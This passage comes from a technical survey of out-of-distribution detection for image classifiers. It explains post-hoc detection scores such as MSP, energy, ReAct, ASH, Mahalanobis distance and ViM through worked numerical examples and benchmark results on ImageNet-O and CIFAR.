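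They also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- The largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of the nearest known class and does not weight features by their relevance to that class. In five tests, the largest logit had an AUROC of 73% to 88%, and the Mahalanobis score 45% to 63%.
- Hiding a known object should make it look unknown. When they blurred the known objects in the PASCAL photographs, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
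- Learning extra classes should improve detection, because it produces more specific features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, training on 80 additional classes raised AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though the detection score still used only the ten original logits.

The first result is the weakest evidence, because a distance score can fail for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The third is stronger evidence, because images of new classes activated fewer features than images of known classes did, even when the features were richer.

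If detectors flag images because familiar features are absent, they should fail whenever something familiar is present. Dietterich and Guyer point out that when a photograph shows a known object next to an unknown one, the known object will produce a large logit and the detector will accept the image. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a related failure, in which a detector that relies only on familiar features consistently misses anomalies made up of new features the network represents poorly. It proposes counting whatever the familiar features leave unexplained as evidence of novelty, which reduced misses.

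Even if the hypothesis is true, new classes could still leave traces of their own in the feature vector. Such traces may partly explain why the Residual score beat the MSP on ImageNet-O.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and concluded that classifiers apply some concepts too broadly. The networks they examined labelled thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, and labelled bicycles and even circles as tricycles. The networks also seemed to rely heavily on colour and texture. Because training attaches a label to the whole image, networks can also learn the background as part of a class. They associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

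This could also affect unknown classes. If snow alone is good evidence for "shovel", an unlisted tool lying in the snow may get that label. But Hendrycks and colleagues described these errors on ImageNet-A, whose images show known classes, and said only that some of them may also explain the results on ImageNet-O. They did not count how often each error occurred. They also chose the images for the two datasets differently. An ImageNet-A photograph had to get a wrong label, with no more than 15% for the right one, whereas an ImageNet-O photograph had to get a confident label. Some cues that cause mistakes on ImageNet-A may therefore be too weak to cause the confident predictions on ImageNet-O.

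### Whether more accurate classifiers are better at detection

If classifiers are confident about unknown classes because their features are too coarse, then classifiers that distinguish known classes better should also be better at detecting unknown ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found such a link. On the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. That figure combines datasets of very different difficulty, from handwritten digits to a reduced version of ImageNet, so some of the correlation arises because classifiers score higher on both measures when the dataset is easy.

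The ImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues avoid this problem because all the networks had the same 1,000 known classes. The researchers chose 1,000 "easy" and 1,000 "hard" unknown classes from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, based on each class's distance from the known classes in the WordNet hierarchy.

| Networks compared | Unknown classes | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
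| Several architectures | easy | 0.63 |
| Several architectures | hard | 0.88 |
| Five ResNets of different depths | easy | 1.00 |
| Five ResNets of different depths | hard | 0.99 |

One vision transformer did not follow the trend, but it had first trained on ImageNet-21K and so had already learned some of the supposedly unknown classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. They argue that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. This argument also assumes that calibration on known classes carries over to unknown ones, which training does not guarantee.

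Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC has a simpler explanation. The MSP is often low for images of known classes that the classifier mislabels, which makes them hard to tell apart from unknown images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how well detectors separate unknown images from known images that the classifier labels correctly and, separately, from those it mislabels. For the MSP, the AUROC was 90.7% in the first case and 67.7% in the second. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. If both stayed the same while accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise from 83.8% to 86.1%, although the classifier had become no better at recognising that a class is unknown.

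Krumpl and colleagues also tested the link between accuracy and detection more strictly. They compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, using 21 detection scores and eight sets of unknown images. Below the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to suggest that higher accuracy does much harm, but means it is no longer a useful guide to detection.

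Some recent detection scores did much worse on networks with modern training, while others barely changed. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to techniques such as blending two training photographs, which improve accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more.

The two sets of results are compatible. Vaze and colleagues' five ResNets differed in depth, and a deeper network may learn finer features as well as becoming more accurate. The networks in the later study all had the same depth, so any gain in accuracy had to come from the training method. Vaze and colleagues did improve detection through training alone on a small benchmark, where longer training and stronger augmentation helped raise the MSP's AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%. But their baseline was weak, and Krumpl and colleagues would also expect accuracy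 to help in that case.

On ImageNet-O, deeper ResNets follow the upward trend without gaining much from it, and even ResNet-152 stays close to chance.

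## Detection scores computed from the classifier's outputs

ResNet-152 performed near chance on ImageNet-O with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the detection score, which discards much of what the classifier computes. Researchers have proposed many other post-hoc scores. Some keep the size of the logits, some use the probabilities of all the labels, and some use logits computed after changing the network's activations or weights.

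### MaxLogit and energy

MaxLogit is the largest logit, without softmax:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_k z_k$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced MaxLogit for classifiers with many labels. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains that a longer list of labels usually contains more classes that resemble each other, which lowers the classifier's confidence on known images. If the classifier gives two similar breeds a logit of 9 each for a photograph of a dog, the photograph's MSP is at most 50%. Its MaxLogit is still 9, the same as for a dog whose breed is obvious.

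The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The name comes from physics, where the same expression with a minus sign is a free energy. Here are the three scores for the two photographs with logits (9, 4, 2) and (6, 1, −1), which have the same softmax probabilities.

| Score | Logits (9, 4, 2) | Logits (6, 1, −1) |
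|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MaxLogit | 9 | 6 |
| Energy | 9.008 | 6.008 |

MaxLogit and energy both separate the photographs, and a threshold of 7 would accept one and reject the other. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example in which a classifier was 99% confident about a photograph of a house number, an unknown class, and almost 100% confident about a photograph of a known class. The energy scores of these two photographs were 7.11 and 11.19, respectively.

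Energy equals MaxLogit minus the logarithm of the MSP. The logarithm is close to zero when the classifier is confident, so energy and MaxLogit are then almost the same. Energy is higher than MaxLogit when the classifier is unsure, which can be a disadvantage. For example, an image with logits of (5, 5, 5) has an energy of 6.10, and an image with logits of (6, 0, 0) has an energy of 6.005. The first image therefore scores as slightly more familiar, even though it fits every label equally well. Its MSP is 33%, compared with 99.5% for the second image.

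Energy and MaxLogit depend on trained networks' tendency to produce smaller logits for unfamiliar images, which the training loss does not enforce. Adding the same number to every logit of an image changes both scores but leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged. Ordinary training therefore gives little reason to believe the usual theoretical argument for energy, which treats the classifier as a model of how common each image is, with a density proportional to the sum of the exponentials of its logits.

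The largest logit does tend to be higher for known classes, at least on average. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it averaged 9.0 for known classes, 7.7 for the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 and 5.5 for house numbers. Even so, MaxLogit and energy did worse than the MSP at the usual threshold, with an average FPR95 of 48% over six sets of unknown images, against 37% for the MSP. All three had an AUROC of about 90%.

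### KL-matching and GEN

KL-matching compares all of an image's probabilities with the pattern that is typical of each known class. A classifier that sees a monarch may give some probability to other butterflies but hardly any to umbrellas. The method first averages the softmax probabilities of held-out known images to make one template per class, and it doesn't need the images' true labels. It then measures how far a new image's probabilities are from each template, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and keeps the smallest distance:

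$$S_{\text{KL}} = -\min_k \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}}$$

where d_{k,j} is the probability of label j in the template for class k.

Suppose the monarch template is 90% monarch, 9% another butterfly and 1% umbrella. An image with exactly these probabilities has a distance of 0. An image with 90% monarch, 1% another butterfly and 9% umbrella has a distance of 0.18, even though its MSP is the same. The method fails when an image of an unknown class produces the same pattern as a known class, which might happen with a viceroy butterfly.

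KL-matching also needs extra images and a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes, each image must be compared with 1,000 templates of 1,000 entries each, or a million terms. With the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K, this would be about 477 million. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* introduced KL-matching alongside MaxLogit, found that they performed about equally well, and used only MaxLogit in its later experiments because it was more convenient. On CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues found that KL-matching did much worse than the MSP, with an FPR95 of 74% compared with 57% for the MSP.

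GEN, short for generalized entropy, measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula as

$$S_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p_{(m)}\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

where p_(1) is the largest probability, p_(2) the next largest, and so on. Someone must choose M, the number of labels to include, and γ, an exponent between 0 and 1.

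A small γ lets very small probabilities add a lot to the sum. If γ is 0.1, a label with a probability of 50% contributes 0.87, and a label with 0.1% still contributes 0.50. If an image's top label has 99% and the remaining 1% goes to a single label, the GEN score is −1.26. If the 1% is split equally among ten labels, the score is −5.64, which indicates a much less familiar image. The limit M keeps hundreds of nearly irrelevant labels from dominating the sum.

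GEN and KL-matching are both computed from the softmax probabilities, so neither can distinguish the photographs with logits (9, 4, 2) and (6, 1, −1), which have the same probabilities. In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, GEN had a better AUROC than the MSP (90.3% against 89.8%) but a worse FPR95 (41% against 37%).

### ODIN and LogitGap

ODIN modifies the MSP in two ways. It divides every logit by a temperature T before softmax, and it slightly alters the image to make the classifier more confident. The steps are:

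1. Run the image through the network and compute the probability of the top label at temperature T.
2. Work out, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower that probability.
3. Change every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it.
4. Run the altered image through the network and use its top probability at temperature T as the score.

*Igeood* (2022) writes the change to the image as

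$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\bigr)$$

where ŷ is the top label. The method relies on this change raising the probability more for known images than for unknown ones. It needs a second pass through the network and a gradient calculation, which makes it slower than the MSP.

Raising the temperature doesn't change the top label, but it can change which of two images ranks higher. At T = 1, labels with logits far below the largest hardly affect the MSP. As T grows, the ranking approaches the ranking by the largest logit minus the average logit, where every label counts equally in the average. This difference is 9 − 5 = 4 for the logits (9, 4, 2) and 6 − 2 = 4 for (6, 1, −1), so temperature alone cannot separate these photographs either.

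LogitGap, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses nearly the same quantity. It averages the gaps between the largest logit and the next N − 1:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\bigl(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\bigr)$$

Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap has an advantage over the MSP when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 labels. But at temperatures that high, the MSP and a LogitGap that uses all the labels rank images almost identically. Any practical advantage over a high-temperature MSP must therefore come mainly from leaving out the lowest logits, which Liang and colleagues found to be similar for known and unknown images.

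### ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE

Four other methods address the problem that an image of an unknown class can get a large logit from a few unusually strong entries in its feature vector. They alter the network's last steps and then usually compute the energy score from the new logits.

ReAct caps each entry of the feature vector h at a constant c, replacing h with min(h, c). The cap is normally a high percentile of the values produced by images of known classes, so it changes the features of most of these images only slightly.

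In a hypothetical network with four features and two labels, label A has the weights (1, 1, 0.5, 0) and label B has the weights (0, 0, 0, 1). A known image has the feature vector (2, 2, 1, 1), so its logits are 4.5 and 1. An unknown image has the feature vector (0.6, 0.4, 8, 0), so its logits are 5 and 0. The unknown image has the higher energy, 5.01 against 4.53, because its third feature is so large. Capping every feature at 2.5 reduces the 8 to 2.5 and lowers the unknown image's logit for A to 0.6 + 0.4 + 1.25 = 2.25. Its energy falls to 2.35, while the known image's energy stays at 4.53.

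DICE, from 2022, removes weights instead of clipping features. It estimates each weight's typical contribution to a logit by multiplying the weight by the average value of its feature over the training images, then sets the weights with the smallest contributions to zero. If the known image above is typical, the contributions to label A are 2, 2 and 0.5, and the contribution to label B is 1. Setting the weight that contributes 0.5 to zero removes the connection through which the 8 reached label A.

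ASH, from 2023, removes the smallest activations of each image, often the great majority of them. In its best-known version, it then multiplies the remaining ones by

$$r = \exp\left(\frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations kept}}\right)$$

If an image's activation is spread over many features, the kept ones make up a smaller share of the total, so r is larger. An image dominated by one large activation has an r close to e (about 2.7). SCALE multiplies by the same kind of factor but keeps all the activations. If both methods compute the factor from the larger half of the activations, r is 4.48 for the known image in the example and 2.85 for the unknown one.

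| Method | Energy of known image | Energy of unknown image |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| ReAct | 4.53 | 2.35 |
| DICE | 4.05 | 1.31 |
| ASH | 17.93 | 13.10 |
| SCALE | 20.17 | 14.24 |

All four methods rank the known image first in this example, which has the kind of spike they are designed for. They also do well in many tests with ResNet-50. *ReAct* (2021) reports an FPR95 about 25 points lower than ODIN's, the best earlier score in its comparison. It also finds that clipping works best on the layer just before the logits.

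In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) questioned ReAct's assumption that unknown images produce sharper peaks. They found that the features of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, were on average weaker and less variable than those of the known classes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ReAct worsened detection of these images, raising the energy score's FPR95 from 15% to 23%.

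BATS clips features for a different reason, based on the expectation that a classifier responds unreliably to extreme values, in known and unknown images alike, because such values are rare in training. It limits each feature to a range around its typical value, using averages and spreads already stored in the network's normalisation layers. With a ResNet-50 and four sets of images showing species, scenes and textures, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 58%, ReAct 32% and BATS 27%.

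### Results on ImageNet-O

Zhu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, where BATS raised AUROC from 56.7% to 64.5%. They don't say in the text which method scored 56.7%, so these figures don't show how much clipping improved on the energy score alone. On the four test sets of species, scenes and textures, BATS had an average AUROC of 94.3%.

Clipping may help less on ImageNet-O because many of its images produce large logits without extreme activations. An image of a T. rex may activate the same features as an image of a triceratops, which leaves little to clip. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

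Liang and colleagues (2025) compared the scores directly on ImageNet-O, but used CLIP instead of an ordinary classifier. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and labels an image by comparing it with the names of the known classes. The table gives their results with all 1,000 ImageNet classes known and with only 100 randomly chosen classes known.

| Score | FPR95, 1,000 classes (%) | AUROC, 1,000 classes (%) | FPR95, 100 classes (%) | AUROC, 100 classes (%) |
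|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.6 | 75.6 | 54.1 | 89.0 |
| MaxLogit | 77.2 | 77.9 | 48.0 | 90.1 |
| MSP | 75.9 | 79.5 | 48.6 | 90.9 |
| LogitGap | 72.4 | 81.3 | 43.7 | 92.0 |

With 1,000 known classes, even LogitGap accepted 72% of the ImageNet-O images. The FPR95 of every score fell by more than 25 points when there were only 100 known classes, partly because many ImageNet-O images no longer had a label they resembled. For example, an image of a T. rex is easier to reject when "triceratops" is not one of the labels.

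Energy did worst in both tests, probably because the score rises with every logit, including those below the largest. In a bigger version of CLIP, the largest logit averaged 25.8 for known images and 21.1 for ImageNet-O, while the other logits averaged 11.2 and 12.2. Higher values for the other logits make an unknown image look more familiar under energy but less familiar under MSP and LogitGap. They don't affect MaxLogit. From worst to best AUROC, the order in both tests was energy, MaxLogit, MSP and LogitGap, which fits this explanation.

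The order may be different for an ordinary classifier. CLIP's logits are similarities with a fixed maximum, so their size may be a weaker sign of familiarity than the size of a ResNet's unbounded logits. ImageNet-O may also mislead CLIP less than it misled ResNet-50. In the bigger version, the largest logit averaged 21.1 on ImageNet-O images and 23.9 on texture close-ups.

Wang and colleagues found that, with an ordinary classifier, every score that used only logits or probabilities, including the MSP, did worse on ImageNet-O than Residual and the Mahalanobis score.

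### Why activation methods fail on some networks

ReAct, ASH and SCALE suit networks like ResNet-50, whose feature vectors contain no negative numbers because they come after a ReLU. Vision transformers usually end with a normalisation step that produces both positive and negative entries. This causes a different problem for each method:

- ReAct has a ceiling but no floor, so large negative entries can still distort the logits.
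- ASH removes the lowest values, which in a transformer include strongly negative entries that may be important evidence.
- The factor r in ASH and SCALE stops measuring how widely the activation is spread. If the activations are 3, 2, −2 and −3, they add up to zero, so r is 1 however large they are.

Normalisation also removes much of the variation in the overall size of feature vectors, which these methods use to recognise known images.

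Zhang and colleagues listed the top 15 entries of their ImageNet leaderboard, ranked by AUROC on near-distribution images. Eight of them used ReAct or ASH, all with ResNet-50. The four entries with transformers all used scores based on feature vectors, such as the Mahalanobis score.

Clipping can work on a transformer if it limits both high and low feature values. Zhu and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each feature from 1,500 training images, then clipped every feature to within one standard deviation of its mean. With a vision transformer, this lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 32% to 25% on the four test sets of species, scenes and textures. The transformer had first trained on ImageNet-21K, which probably included images similar to some of the unknown ones, but this applies to the results both with and without clipping.

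Negative activations can't be the whole explanation, because the methods also fail on some convolutional networks. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared detection scores on five convolutional networks in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with ImageNet-1K as the known classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over five sets of images of unknown classes.

| Network | MSP (%) | Energy (%) | ReAct (%) | ASH (%) |
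|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| ResNeXt | 82.0 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.2 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| RegNet | 88.1 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 78.2 |

ReAct and ASH did better than energy on the three relatives of ResNet. On RegNet, ReAct was about 8 points worse than energy and ASH almost 15 points worse, and both did worse than the MSP. The training data also matters. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ASH had an AUROC of 77%, compared with 90% for the MSP.

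One possible reason is the training method. Krumpl and colleagues found that modern training can compress a network's features, which would leave less of the pattern that ReAct and ASH rely on. Park and colleagues did not vary the training method separately from the architecture, so we can't tell from their results which of the two is responsible.

### Choosing the constants

The MSP and MaxLogit have no constants to choose, and neither does energy in its usual form. ODIN has a temperature and a step size, GEN has an exponent and a number of labels, ReAct has a ceiling, and DICE, ASH and SCALE each have a percentage. The best values depend on the network and the known classes, and often on the unknown images too. For example, Zhu and colleagues used the same clipping range for all their CIFAR-10 tests, but a wider range would have lowered the FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet from 18% to 15%.

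Park and colleagues' own score, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy curves as the feature vector changes. It has a constant between 0 and 1 that controls how far it evens out the lengths of feature vectors, and a poor choice of this constant can make detection much worse. The best value on CIFAR-10 was 1, but with 200 ImageNet classes, a value of 1 gave an AUROC of 62%, while a lower value gave 89%.

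Researchers often choose constants by testing several values on images of unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues found that many papers had used the test images themselves for this, which overstates the detectors' performance. Their own benchmark sets aside images for tuning, with unknown classes that do not appear in the test. For ImageNet, these are 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that collection is one of the test sets. This avoids tuning on the test images, but it still assumes that the developer has examples similar to the images the detector will receive, which may not be true if the developer doesn't know what users will upload.

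Some recent methods create artificial unknown images from known ones. Liang and colleagues blend the feature vectors of known images from different classes and add random noise, then choose the number of logits that best separates the blends from the originals. For ImageNet this gave 88 logits, while their simple rule of using 20% of the labels gave 200. AUROC on ImageNet-O was nearly the same for both, at 81.5% with 88 logits and 81.3% with 200.

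Park and colleagues instead delete the logit of an image's true label, as if its class were not on the list. The remaining logits still come from a photograph of a known class, so they may not resemble the logits for an image of an unknown class. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, choosing FOLD's constant this way lowered its average AUROC from 85.7% to 84.4%. When FOLD was combined with ReAct, choosing the constant this way lowered AUROC from 88.0% to 83.9%, below that of ReAct alone.

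## Detection scores computed from internal features

ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so two images can have the same logits but quite different feature vectors. Several detection scores therefore measure how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images, either instead of using the logits or in addition to them. These scores differ mainly in how they define distance.

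### The Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a detection score based on the Mahalanobis distance. Plain distance treats all features alike. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by how much the training images vary in that direction, so a large deviation matters little if known images often deviate as much. The method has three steps:

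1. Average the feature vectors of the training images in each class k. This gives the class mean μ_k.
2. Subtract the class mean from each training image's feature vector, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies within classes and which features vary together.
3. Measure the distance from a new image's feature vector h to every class mean, and keep the smallest.

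$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)$$

This is a squared distance, but taking the square root wouldn't change the ranking. The classes share one covariance matrix partly because ImageNet-1K has at most 1,300 training images per class, too few to produce an invertible covariance matrix for 2,048 features.

Suppose a network has only two features and two known classes, with four training images each.

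| Class | Feature vectors of training images | Class mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 5), (8, 5), (5, 4), (5, 6) | (5, 5) |
| B | (2, 12), (8, 12), (5, 11), (5, 13) | (5, 12) |

Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4.5, the second has a variance of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4.5, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.5.

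A known image lies at (9, 5) and an unknown image at (5, 7), and class A is the nearest class for both. Their plain distances from the class mean are 4 and 2, so the unknown image looks more familiar. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 16/4.5 = 3.6 and 4/0.5 = 8. The known image now looks more familiar because it differs from the class mean only in a feature that varies a lot.

The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that the class probabilities then have the same mathematical form as softmax. The assumption is therefore compatible with a softmax classifier, but this doesn't show that it holds. Their better evidence is that labelling images by the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax.

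In one test of the Mahalanobis distance, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject photographs of house numbers. The distance alone had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than the MSP (67.5%) but much worse than ODIN (13.5%). Altering the image slightly, as ODIN does, reduced the FPR95 to 7.7%, and adding distances from the network's earlier layers reduced it further to 3.6%. Most of the method's early success therefore came from these additions.

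The earlier layers did not help on ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues included them with BiT, the 101-layer variant of ResNet, the average AUROC over four test sets was 56%, compared with 77% for the MSP. The average was 87% with only the final feature vector, and researchers now normally use this version.

Combining layers also requires weighting each layer, and the original method learned these weights from examples of known and unknown images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much fitting a detector to unknown images can inflate its results. They fitted a linear detector to the feature vectors of ImageNet classifiers. The average AUROC was 98.9% when the unknown images for fitting and testing came from the same dataset, and 91.7% when they came from different datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the same change lowered it from 94.5% to 74.7%,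 below the 80.8% of a score fitted without any unknown images. The detector had largely learned to recognise a particular dataset. Fitting only 13 summary numbers inflated AUROC by much less, about two points on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-100.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many in which known and unknown images hardly differ. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images without regard to class:

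$$S_{\text{rel}} = -\min_k\,\bigl(\text{MD}_k(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)\bigr)$$

where MD_k is the squared distance to class k and MD_0 is the squared distance to the all-class Gaussian.

In the two-feature example, the eight training images together have a mean of (5, 8.5) and variances of 4.5 and 12.75. The known image at (9, 5) has an MD_0 of 4.5, so its relative distance is 3.6 − 4.5, or about −1.0. The unknown image at (5, 7) has an MD_0 of 0.2 and a relative distance of 7.8. The first feature has the same distribution in both classes, so its contribution cancels, and the gap between the two images' scores widens from 4.4 to 8.8.

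The cancellation can also hide an obvious outlier. An image at (50, 5) is far from all the training images, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 450, but its relative distance is about −1.0, exactly the same as that of the known image at (9, 5).

Ren and colleagues designed the score for near-distribution images. The table gives their AUROC results for networks trained from scratch.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | MSP (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Relative (%) |
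|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Genetic sequences | other genetic sequences | 66.5 | 53.1 | 69.0 |

The relative score beat the ordinary distance in all three tests, but it beat the MSP by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. The relative score was also more stable during training. On the genetic sequences, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66% early in training to 53% at the end, even though the classifier had become more accurate.

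The relative distance often lost its advantage with a large pretrained network. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the variation that the subtraction is meant to cancel.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

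*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method scales every feature vector to a length of 1, stores the scaled vectors of the training images, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest of them:

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

where ĥ is the new image's scaled vector and ĥ_(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored ones.

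Measuring distance to the nearest training images, rather than to the class mean, can help when a class has several distinct appearances. If photographs of a piano form one cluster for the whole instrument and another for close-ups of the keys, the class mean may fall between them, where there are no training images. An unknown image that lands there is close to the class mean but far from its nearest neighbours. The main drawback is storage. For ResNet-50 and all of ImageNet-1K, the method stores about 2.6 billion numbers, although using a random sample of the training images would reduce this.

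Cosine similarity needs only the class means. It measures the angle between an image's feature vector and each mean, and keeps the best match:

$$S_{\cos} = \max_k \frac{h^{T}\mu_k}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert}$$

Neither score uses the length of the feature vector or the covariance matrix. In the two-feature example, the cosine similarity is 0.96 for the known image and 0.99 for the unknown one, so it ranks them in the same wrong order as plain distance. The example exaggerates the effect of ignoring length, which is half the information in a vector with two entries but a tiny part of it in one with 2,048.

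Cosine similarity does surprisingly well for such a simple score. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it and the relative Mahalanobis distance improved on the MSP fairly consistently across classifiers, while the nearest-neighbour score did not.

### ViM

Residual, the score that did much better than the MSP on ImageNet-O, ignores which class an image resembles, while scores based on logits miss much of what Residual measures. Wang and colleagues combined the two in ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, which gives the classifier an extra logit for "none of these":

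1. Shift the feature vectors so that the logits no longer include added constants.
2. Find the main directions of the training images' feature vectors. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 directions for BiT.
3. Remove everything in those directions from the new image's feature vector, and measure the length r of what remains. This is the Residual part of the score.
4. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr has the same average over the training images as the largest logit.
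5. Add αr to the list of logits and apply softmax.

The probability of the extra label indicates how unfamiliar the image is:

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha r}}$$

Suppose two images both have logits of (9, 4, 2), so no score based on logits can separate them. If αr is 4 for the first image and 11 for the second, the probability of the extra label is 0.7% for the first and 88% for the second. Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by the energy score minus αr.

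The table shows the 2022 results on ImageNet-O for six networks.

| Network | MSP, AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis, AUROC (%) | ViM, AUROC (%) | MSP, FPR95 (%) | Mahalanobis, FPR95 (%) | ViM, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 57.1 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 96.9 | 70.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50d | 56.1 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 93.9 | 76.0 | 74.8 |
| RepVGG | 61.7 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 91.3 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| DeiT | 63.7 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
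| Swin | 79.0 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 63.7 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| ViT | 81.9 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 64.9 | 37.0 | 36.8 |

The paper lists ViM's AUROC for DeiT as 95.3%, but this must be a misprint, because the paper's average over four test sets implies 75.3%. The high figures for Swin and ViT are weak evidence of how well unknown classes can be detected, since both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

ViM's AUROC was 10 to 27 points higher than the MSP's on every network, though ImageNet-O puts the MSP at a disadvantage. ViM was not always better at the usual threshold. On DeiT, it accepted slightly more unknown images than the MSP did. On Swin, the energy score had a lower AUROC than ViM (82.3%) but accepted 45.7% of the unknown images, while ViM accepted 59.2%.

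ViM helps most when unknown images have a large residual. With BiT, the average residual was 8.2 for texture close-ups, 5.2 for ImageNet-O and 4.7 for the species photographs of iNaturalist. KL-matching and ReAct both had a higher AUROC than ViM on iNaturalist. A plant from an unknown class can have a small residual because it can consist entirely of patterns that are common in the training images.

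Once the features were available, ViM scored the 2,000 ImageNet-O images in 0.18 seconds, while the Mahalanobis distance took 244 seconds. Multiplying each feature vector once by Σ^(−1/2), as Lee and Kang do, avoids most of that difference, because the Euclidean distance to a class mean transformed in the same way then equals the Mahalanobis distance.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis distance works well with some classifiers and badly with others that are just as accurate. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked by hand for known objects. The FPR95 was 31% for a ViT trained with the augreg recipe and 58% for SwinV2, although SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier.

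Müller and Hein trace the problem to the length of the feature vectors. If features are Gaussian, images of the same class should have feature vectors of nearly the same length, because the squared length is a sum over many features and their random variations largely average out. For example, with 1,024 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, almost all lengths lie between 30 and 34. SwinV2's feature vectors also have 1,024 entries, but their lengths varied far more than they would if the features were Gaussian, both within and between classes.

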